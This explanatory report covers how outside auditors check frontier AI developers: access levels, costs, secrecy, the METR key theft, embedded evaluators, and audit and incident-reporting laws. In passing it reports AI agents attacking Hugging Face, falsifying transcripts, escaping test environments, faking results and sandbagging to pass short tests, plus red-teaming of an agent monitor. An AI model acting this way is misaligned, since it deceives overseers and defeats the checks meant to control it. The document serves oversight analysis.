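Large consulting and security firms already have staff. Accenture, which employs more than 700,000 people, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, are working with Anthropic as evaluators. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations omit important measurements, such as how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. A firm's size is therefore weak evidence that it can audit a frontier model.

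How much these firms can help depends on the type of audit. Stein and colleagues consider audits of governance and security fairly standardised, and think private firms could do them under public oversight. Accountants, compliance officers and security testers have many of the skills required. Tests that use a model's internals need much rarer expertise, and the people who have it can earn more working for the developers. In his interview with Kahn, Brundage suggests combining people from an audit firm, a security firm, a safety nonprofit and a university, so that nobody has to know everything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such a team can make it unclear who is accountable for the result.

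They also want to draw on universities, where many graduate students and researchers have the technical skills and could benefit from the extra income. They propose extra training and accreditation. Unaccredited people would do limited tasks while they learn. Some of those people will later want jobs at the companies they audited, as happens in accounting.

AI tools can increase auditing capacity faster than any training scheme by letting a few people do the work of many, as at OpenAI. But they help least with the tasks for which auditors are scarcest, because someone still has to design the search, notice when the AI misreads something and decide what the evidence means.

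Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a lawsuit could ruin them. Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees before the Enron scandal, effectively ceased to exist within a year, and an organisation of 35 would be far more vulnerable.

METR took about four years to reach 35 people, while the government-funded British institute hired more than 100 technical staff in about two. That suggests a determined government can build a capable team quickly, although it may do so partly by hiring people who would otherwise have worked for another evaluator. In July 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms, and the board began limited inspections of the four largest the following year. It could recruit from an established profession, which AI auditing lacks. Kevin Frazier,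 a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

Illinois requires its first audits in 2028. Existing firms could probably supply enough people by then to check whether developers follow their own written policies, which is mostly what the law requires. Regular, deep investigations of every leading model would need several times as many specialists as METR has now. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing audits were "a really intensive ask", but did not think the challenge insurmountable.

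## Access, computing budget and time: the terms that make an audit workable

The number of specialists an audit needs depends on what it has to establish and on what the developer lets them see. The auditor and developer usually agree on both before testing begins, and bad terms can keep a good team from doing useful work.

### Claims to check, or evidence to publish

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents, worries that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing developers' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that these claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that no developer has published claims that cover all the important questions. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

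A claim like "We monitor our agents effectively" is hard to check, but an auditor could test the claim that "Our monitor flags 95% of attempts to use stolen passwords within an hour."

Cotra thinks outside investigators should produce evidence before anyone has agreed on standards. They would start from a hypothesis about risk, look for ways to test it, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence means. Rival developers would benefit, since they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Publication would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra admits that the OpenAI report fell short of this ideal because it described the investigators' methods but left out their prompts and code.

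She seems right about loss of control, but her objection applies much less to narrow claims, such as whether a committee met before a release. Her remedy also depends on the developer's permission. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's 11-week study of its research, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers could have helped most with that kind of evidence.

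METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. An honest developer gives up very little by granting this right. Such disclosure does not always work well, because some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they protect.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade the audit rather than the company. An audit with a high AAL could still find that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

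| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; decision and computing records; some training data; interviews | Faults outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
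| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. After three weeks of queries, they might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare written procedures with what staff say happened, and use a statistical signature to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, which makes it harder for a developer to swap models after the audit.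 AAL-2 can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators had already carried out early pilots at that level, so a rule requiring it would not have to wait for new techniques. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier, where a mistaken finding could do more harm. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if someone invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. METR's study at Anthropic, which used interviews and internal records, met some of the conditions for AAL-2.

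The higher levels require auditors to show that they know about all of the developer's important activity. This takes compute accounting, a record of how the developer's chips were used that is complete enough to reveal an undisclosed training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their time. The missing 3% comes to 72,000 chip-hours a day. Over 39 days that adds up to 2.8 million chip-hours, about what DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model, so the gap could hide a run of that size.

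AAL-4 must remain reliable even if the developer tampers with the records. It would use chips that can prove what they have run, unannounced inspections, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms-control treaties. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

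Estimated audit costs run from $300,000 for the cheapest AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels, though the people who made these estimates call them very uncertain. METR's later price of over $10 million for two months is far higher, perhaps because METR plans to spend much more on computing.

### Auditing the company and not only the model

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. An auditor could have tested OpenAI's public models thoroughly and reported the results accurately without examining that model.

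An auditor can be right about the part examined but wrong about the company's overall risk, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer has many models at once, including early versions, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the developer gives an audited model a new tool or loosens a filter, the old finding may no longer hold, even though the weights are the same.

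A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when a program chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even if a model has worrying abilities. Anyone who stole poorly guarded weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

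For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance along with the models. Governance includes who makes safety decisions, who writes the internal reports and what those people stand to gain. An auditor who knows this can judge how far to trust a document. But this wider audit needs more people with more kinds of expertise, and nobody yet has a standard way to combine the findings into one judgement about a company.

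### METR's request, and what "access" includes

In its October 2026 proposal for investigating loss-of-control risks, METR asks for enough capacity to process about 400 million input tokens a minute, the same limit OpenAI allowed on the investigators' third visit. METR concedes that less would probably be enough.

The request addresses the volume of text that agents produce. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, the full rate would cost $2,000 a minute, and $10 million would pay for only about 83 hours. METR must therefore want the capacity for short bursts. If OpenAI's transcripts held 6.5 billion tokens, an AI could read them all once in 16 minutes at the full rate, or in 2.7 hours at a tenth of it. At the full rate, investigators could revise their question after each result and search again several times in a morning. At the slower rate, they could run about three searches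 in a working day. This is less convenient but quite workable, which supports METR's concession. Neither rate would give people more time to check what the AI found.

The most detailed account of evaluators' access, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), grades access to the model, information about it, and time, but has no separate scale for computing capacity. It uses these grades to define three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 "grey-box" access (a limited view of the internals) with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information.

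These levels describe what a developer hands over, while the AALs describe how much confidence the finished audit deserves. The two schemes also use the access labels slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token, in the black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A contract that promises "black-box access" should therefore list what the auditor will receive.

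Different kinds of access let evaluators test different things. An evaluator can tell whether a model lacks an ability or is declining to use it by testing a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Permission to train the model further lets the evaluator bring out abilities that prompts miss. Token probabilities let evaluators estimate rare behaviour from fewer samples, but they can also help an outsider work out details of the model's architecture. White-box access allows the widest range of tests and carries the greatest risk of leaks. Even white-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will recognise an unfamiliar fault, as the experiments with lie detectors showed.

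Information from the developer can matter as much as access to the model. At the minimal level, a developer might only confirm that its own results do not contradict the evaluator's. At the comprehensive level, it would share full test reports and let the evaluator search the training data under supervision, as METR proposed for serious incidents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer evaluation occupies the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 days that the version tested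 differs substantially from the one released.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. An auditor who works with several developers might also accidentally reveal one developer's trade secrets to another.

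Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score will partly reflect memorisation. In biology, publishing the answer key may itself be dangerous.

One solution is for auditors to work in the developer's offices on its monitored computers, so that weights and documents never leave. Companies planning a merger already do something similar by letting a separate "clean team" read confidential information that the people making commercial decisions cannot see. On-site work protects the developer much better than the auditor, because the auditor's tests run on the developer's machines. A contract can forbid the developer to look at the tests or train on them. Auditors can also hide distinctive strings in the test material. If a later model reproduces one, it has probably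 trained on that material, but this reveals a breach only after it has happened.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both the developer and the auditor. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and each sees only the results they have agreed to share. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AISI have tried this using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

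Under staged disclosure, a few auditors see the most sensitive material, and the company's board and perhaps a regulator receive the full report. The public gets a shorter version and has to trust the people who saw the rest.

Deeper access can make the public report less informative. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's 11-week study drew on much more and lost much more to redaction. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare two audits, because an auditor who has seen little has few secrets to remove.

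Auditors must also keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR warns staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something by elimination. These restrictions probably cause some loss of quality control, because fewer colleagues can check each result.

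### A stolen key

The theft of METR's credits in March 2026 shows how access can go wrong. According to METR, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app disabled the login without warning. The attacker asked an agent for its API key (the password that gives a program access to a model), got it, and used it for three weeks.

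METR did not notice the theft sooner partly because an evaluator's normal work looks a lot like it. METR's tests use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to put a spending limit on the key. With a key that allowed 400 million tokens a minute, at $5 per million, thieves could have used the same $600,000 worth of credits in five hours. A developer that grants METR's request should therefore set a spending limit and an alarm at the same time.

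METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the key worked only for public models. But in May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR learned from an independent security researcher that a flaw in one of its public tools could have exposed unpublished results, including some sensitive data that staff had put in the wrong database. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw.

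Both incidents show why a developer should consider the auditor's defences before handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Neither shows that outside access is too dangerous to allow, especially since developers have been robbed too. METR has since hired a head of security and added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

### When to look, and how closely

An audit done just before release comes too late to prevent harm during development, as METR argued in January 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face later showed. Charnock and colleagues list versions saved during training among the things a developer could share. Evaluators who test these versions can give an earlier warning, but the developer has to keep each one available, and the finished model may behave differently.

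Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to monitor settings that may change daily. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should be before a finding lapses. Auditors will spend their time repeating work if the threshold is too low, and people will rely on findings that are no longer true if it is too high.

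Continuous review can vary in scope and depth. METR wants regular outside assessments of how every developer uses AI internally, and tentatively planned to repeat its review of four companies in late 2026. Between these reviews, small teams can learn a lot from shorter projects on well-chosen systems. METR's *Updates* describes one in which an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

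Matching the depth of an investigation to the risk saves the most money. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder. Investigating all of them at $10 million each would cost $440 million. METR asks companies to track every serious incident but investigate only the worst in depth. For new models, Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the result.

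Someone has to judge the risk before the audit that is supposed to measure it, and a developer may call an update minor when it is not. Auditors could run a short test on every version and examine more closely any that scores unexpectedly well, but the short test would miss a model that deliberately underperforms.

Earlier results can save work if auditors reuse them carefully. A sound review of how a safety committee works may stay valid through several releases. If a model could break into a network in March, the same model with the same tools can presumably still do so in April. But if it failed to break in, auditors can infer little about its successor. A safeguard that worked with one model also needs retesting with the next, because a more capable model may get around it.

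Good-faith testers also need legal protection. A tester who tries to make a model write malicious code looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and may fear a lawsuit or a blocked account. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect testers who follow established practice. Without that condition, an evaluator who left a powerful model on a badly protected server could claim the same protection as a careful one. A safe harbour only protects testers when they use the access they already have, and does not give them more.

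### One imagined audit

Suppose a developer says that its monitor catches at least 95% of attempts by its internal agents to use passwords they were not given, and raises an alarm within an hour. The developer and an auditor agree that the audit will test whether this was true of the monitor in use in March, and they allow 20 business days and $500,000 for it.

The team has six people. Two have experience training language models, two are security testers, one reviews records and interviews staff, and one leads the work and signs the report. They work in the developer's offices on its computers. They can run the internal agents, read the complete March logs, see how the monitor works, and talk to the staff who answer its alarms. They don't need the weights, because they are examining the monitor, not the model's intentions.

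| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Six people for 20 eight-hour days at $150 an hour | $144,000 |
| Four AI searches of 10 billion tokens of logs at $5 per million | $200,000 |
| 100 staged password attempts at $200 each | $20,000 |
| Secure equipment and a check of the auditor's own defences | $36,000 |
| Reserve for following up surprises | $100,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

In the first week, the auditors confirm that the March monitor is still running unchanged, and compare the logs with separate network records to see whether anything is missing. One AI search of the logs takes a little over four hours at 40 million tokens a minute, so the team can manage with a tenth of the capacity METR asks for. The AI looks for real attempts that the monitor missed, and people check a random sample of the passages where it found nothing.

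The auditors then have agents make 100 attempts, without telling the staff who watch the alarms when to expect them. If the monitor caught only 95% of such attempts, it would have less than a 4% chance of missing at most one of the 100. One miss or none therefore supports the developer's claim at the usual 95% confidence level. Two misses would leave the question open. The attempts have to differ from one another, since auditors would learn little about other tricks from 100 versions of the same one.

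Meanwhile, the two security testers look for ways past the monitor. The auditors report any method that works every time, even if the monitor caught all 100 staged attempts, because a capable agent might find it too.

Under the contract, the developer can correct factual errors and remove technical details that would help an attacker, but it cannot remove the number of misses, the auditors' conclusion or the statement of what it redacted. Although the interviews and internal records resemble AAL-2, the auditors would probably have to rate this audit AAL-1 because they spent a month on one system. Their finding would lapse as soon as the developer changed the monitor, replaced the model behind the agents or gave them wider permissions.

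## Who appoints, pays and publishes: company schemes and laws

In the imagined audit, the developer gave up any say over the number of misses and the auditors' conclusion. A real developer can refuse such terms unless a law imposes them. Some companies have begun to give evaluators access on terms that the companies largely wrote. Several governments have also begun to write rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

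In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei wants developers to slow down together, and rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it. He committed Anthropic to the step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

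Six METR staff had started work by mid-October. Anthropic gave them company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. This arrangement gives auditors access to people, which Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, said they need more than access to documents.

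In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run of agents continue, and the outsiders who arrived a month later had no mandate to examine that decision. An embedded evaluator could have asked about it the same week. But EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Much of what an evaluator learns from conversations in an office is not repeatable, because a second team can't have the same conversations.

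Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, which could limit how much of the reasoning readers can check. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

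### Whether guests can check their host

Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The argument about independence rests partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would usually have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard.

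The field is small, and many people who can judge a training run have worked with or live among the people who do the training. Applying the accountants' rule to METR as a whole might leave nobody to do the work. It seems more practical to apply it to individuals, since someone whose partner works at Anthropic could evaluate Google instead. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports on companies.

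Evaluators who share an office with the people they evaluate may also come to adopt their views without being pressured. METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. This is some evidence against the crudest kind of capture, but METR's reviewers did not have desks at Anthropic at the time, and METR has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of another report to protect its working relationships. Rotating the team would help. American law does this for company audits by making the lead partner step down after five years. Asking a second team, based elsewhere, to judge the same evidence independently would also help.

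Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors are public officials, and a bank cannot remove them. METR itself says in an undated note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

Gyges also says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence for that is weaker, because Amodei has asked for laws on the subject. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

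In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the incentives are as strong as Amodei says, that is a reason to let someone else design the checks.

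Defenders of the arrangement can reply that outside testers now get deep access only if the company consents, so the alternative to a flawed scheme may be no scheme. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September, a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. The UK AISI did test a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In December Chris Elmore, a British minister, said in a written answer, *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the institute has a strong relationship with Anthropic and continues to test the most capable models before release. Anthropic was free to refuse in September, and no British law would have stopped it from refusing again.

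This reply justifies using voluntary access while nothing better exists. It does not justify treating a developer as if it were under supervision.

### A report that Parliament cannot read

A dispute over METR's heavily redacted study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research showed the limits of voluntary publication. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version.

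Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote that the redactions removed highly commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers' work. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, calling this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there is a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that these companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

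Byrne is more convincing about rivals, because a committee of MPs does not train AI models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, and few MPs could judge the technical evidence. As a form of staged disclosure, UK AISI staff could read the evidence for the MPs and say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

In this dispute, METR had the right to publish, but the company it had assessed still decided whether an elected committee could read the evidence. A law could require developers to give the unredacted report to a named public body while letting them keep trade secrets out of the public version.

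### Laws that require audits and laws that license auditors

In the United States, Illinois requires yearly audits, but the developer hires the auditor. California has focused on who may conduct audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can verify frontier models (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). AB 1405 covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company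 needs to comply with state law, so it could exclude an investigation of whether a model might deceive its developer.

California's first certificates are due in the same month that Illinois's audit requirement begins, so developers who want a certified auditor for Illinois may find none available. The agency also has to decide what makes a verifier competent before the field agrees on it. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A certified organisation may therefore be independent and careful but still lack a reliable way to test a model.

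Two earlier state laws require disclosure but not audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report how far third parties took part in their risk assessments. A developer can comply by reporting that no third party took part. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has similar publication rules.

| Law | Outside check | How auditors qualify | Penalty or other power |
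|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly audit from January 2028 | The developer retains an independent auditor | Up to $3 million, in the bill that NetChoice opposed |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | None imposed by these laws alone | State certification and a state register | Unregistered auditors may not do covered audits |
| California, SB 53 | None; the developer discloses any it used | No rule | Up to $1 million per violation |
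| New York, RAISE Act | None | No rule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Commission may appoint independent experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion. A single $3 million penalty is less than a third of METR's price for a two-month investigation, so a developer that cared only about money might choose the fine over a thorough audit. But customers and investors would notice the violation, which could cost the company far more.

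The EU also goes furthest on access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, if documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June, as Stan reports. The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models. It makes an exception if a developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. This exception is realistic while evaluators are so scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard.

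Congress has not required audits. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill that has not become law, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only a pledge by companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published proposals for a federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. In June, Amodei proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which a bad result could block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published a framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress enacted pre-emption first, it could cancel Illinois's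 audits before a federal replacement existed.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Investigators can examine an incident only if they hear about it, and the reporting rules are narrow. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events. The first two are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights or tampering with them, but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

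As Amodei notes, the attack on Hugging Face hurt no one and did little economic damage, so the first three descriptions would not fit. The fourth might, because agents falsified some of their transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to decide for itself that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline does not help if a company decides that an incident does not need to be reported.

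The EU has a similar difficulty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is uncertain and depends on the definition of "serious incident". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It is unclear whether copying a company's private code qualifies.

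OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. It has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and recommends reading the reporting duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

### Small firms and size thresholds

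A compulsory audit has a largely fixed cost, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's income. The cheapest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels costs about $300,000, by one estimate.

| Yearly revenue | $300,000 audit | $10 million investigation |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.5% | 50% |
| $500 million | 0.06% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.0006% | 0.02% |

Legislators have answered the objection mainly by setting thresholds. The heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. New York settled on the same revenue figure. For a company that size, the cheap audit is a trivial expense, but the cost of a METR-style investigation every year would be noticeable.

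In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its rules for high-risk AI would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures are not a sound basis for predicting the cost of auditing a frontier model, because the Commission had in mind products worth about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants.

Thresholds have their own faults. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broader frontier bill that would have required yearly audits. He objected that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting. A revenue threshold exempts a company that trains a dangerous model before earning much revenue. A computing threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, developers can match today's 10^26-operation model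 in two years with a quarter of the computing, well below the threshold. A threshold based on measured ability would follow the risk more closely, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

The thresholds weaken the suspicion that large companies support audits to burden their rivals, because a rule that starts at $500 million in revenue burdens OpenAI and spares most start-ups. OpenAI backed both California bills, and Xinhua reports that the company urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Large companies could gain more from having one federal law instead of many state ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because they might fragment standards further.

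### Who pays the auditor

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free credits, including roughly $400,000 worth from OpenAI.

METR could have afforded the bill, which was about 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it had recently raised, although a $10 million investigation would take 14%. But paying would have solved only part of the problem, because only OpenAI could sell access to its unreleased models, and it limited how fast the investigators could use them. A rule requiring developers to supply auditors with enough capacity at a published price would do more for independence than a donation to cover the bill.

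Anthropic is also trying the more traditional arrangement, in which the company pays. It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's share, the money would make up only 0.3% of its yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so it would pass Anthropic's own test of financial independence. But Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the work, might depend on it heavily. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI and has a business group devoted to Anthropic's products, which gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy, comparable to the one Arthur Andersen had with Enron.

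*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports this view. Polluting factories there hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

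The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the central fund. Pollution is also much easier to measure twice than a model's intentions. Still, a public body could copy the whole scheme by collecting a levy from AI developers, assigning the auditors and paying a second team to repeat part of the work. Banks also pay for their own supervision, which suggests that charging the inspected company does little harm if it can't choose the inspector.

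Government testers charge no fees and can handle classified information about weapons, but they answer to politicians whose priorities change. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. Although the British government fully funds the institute, the institute still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.
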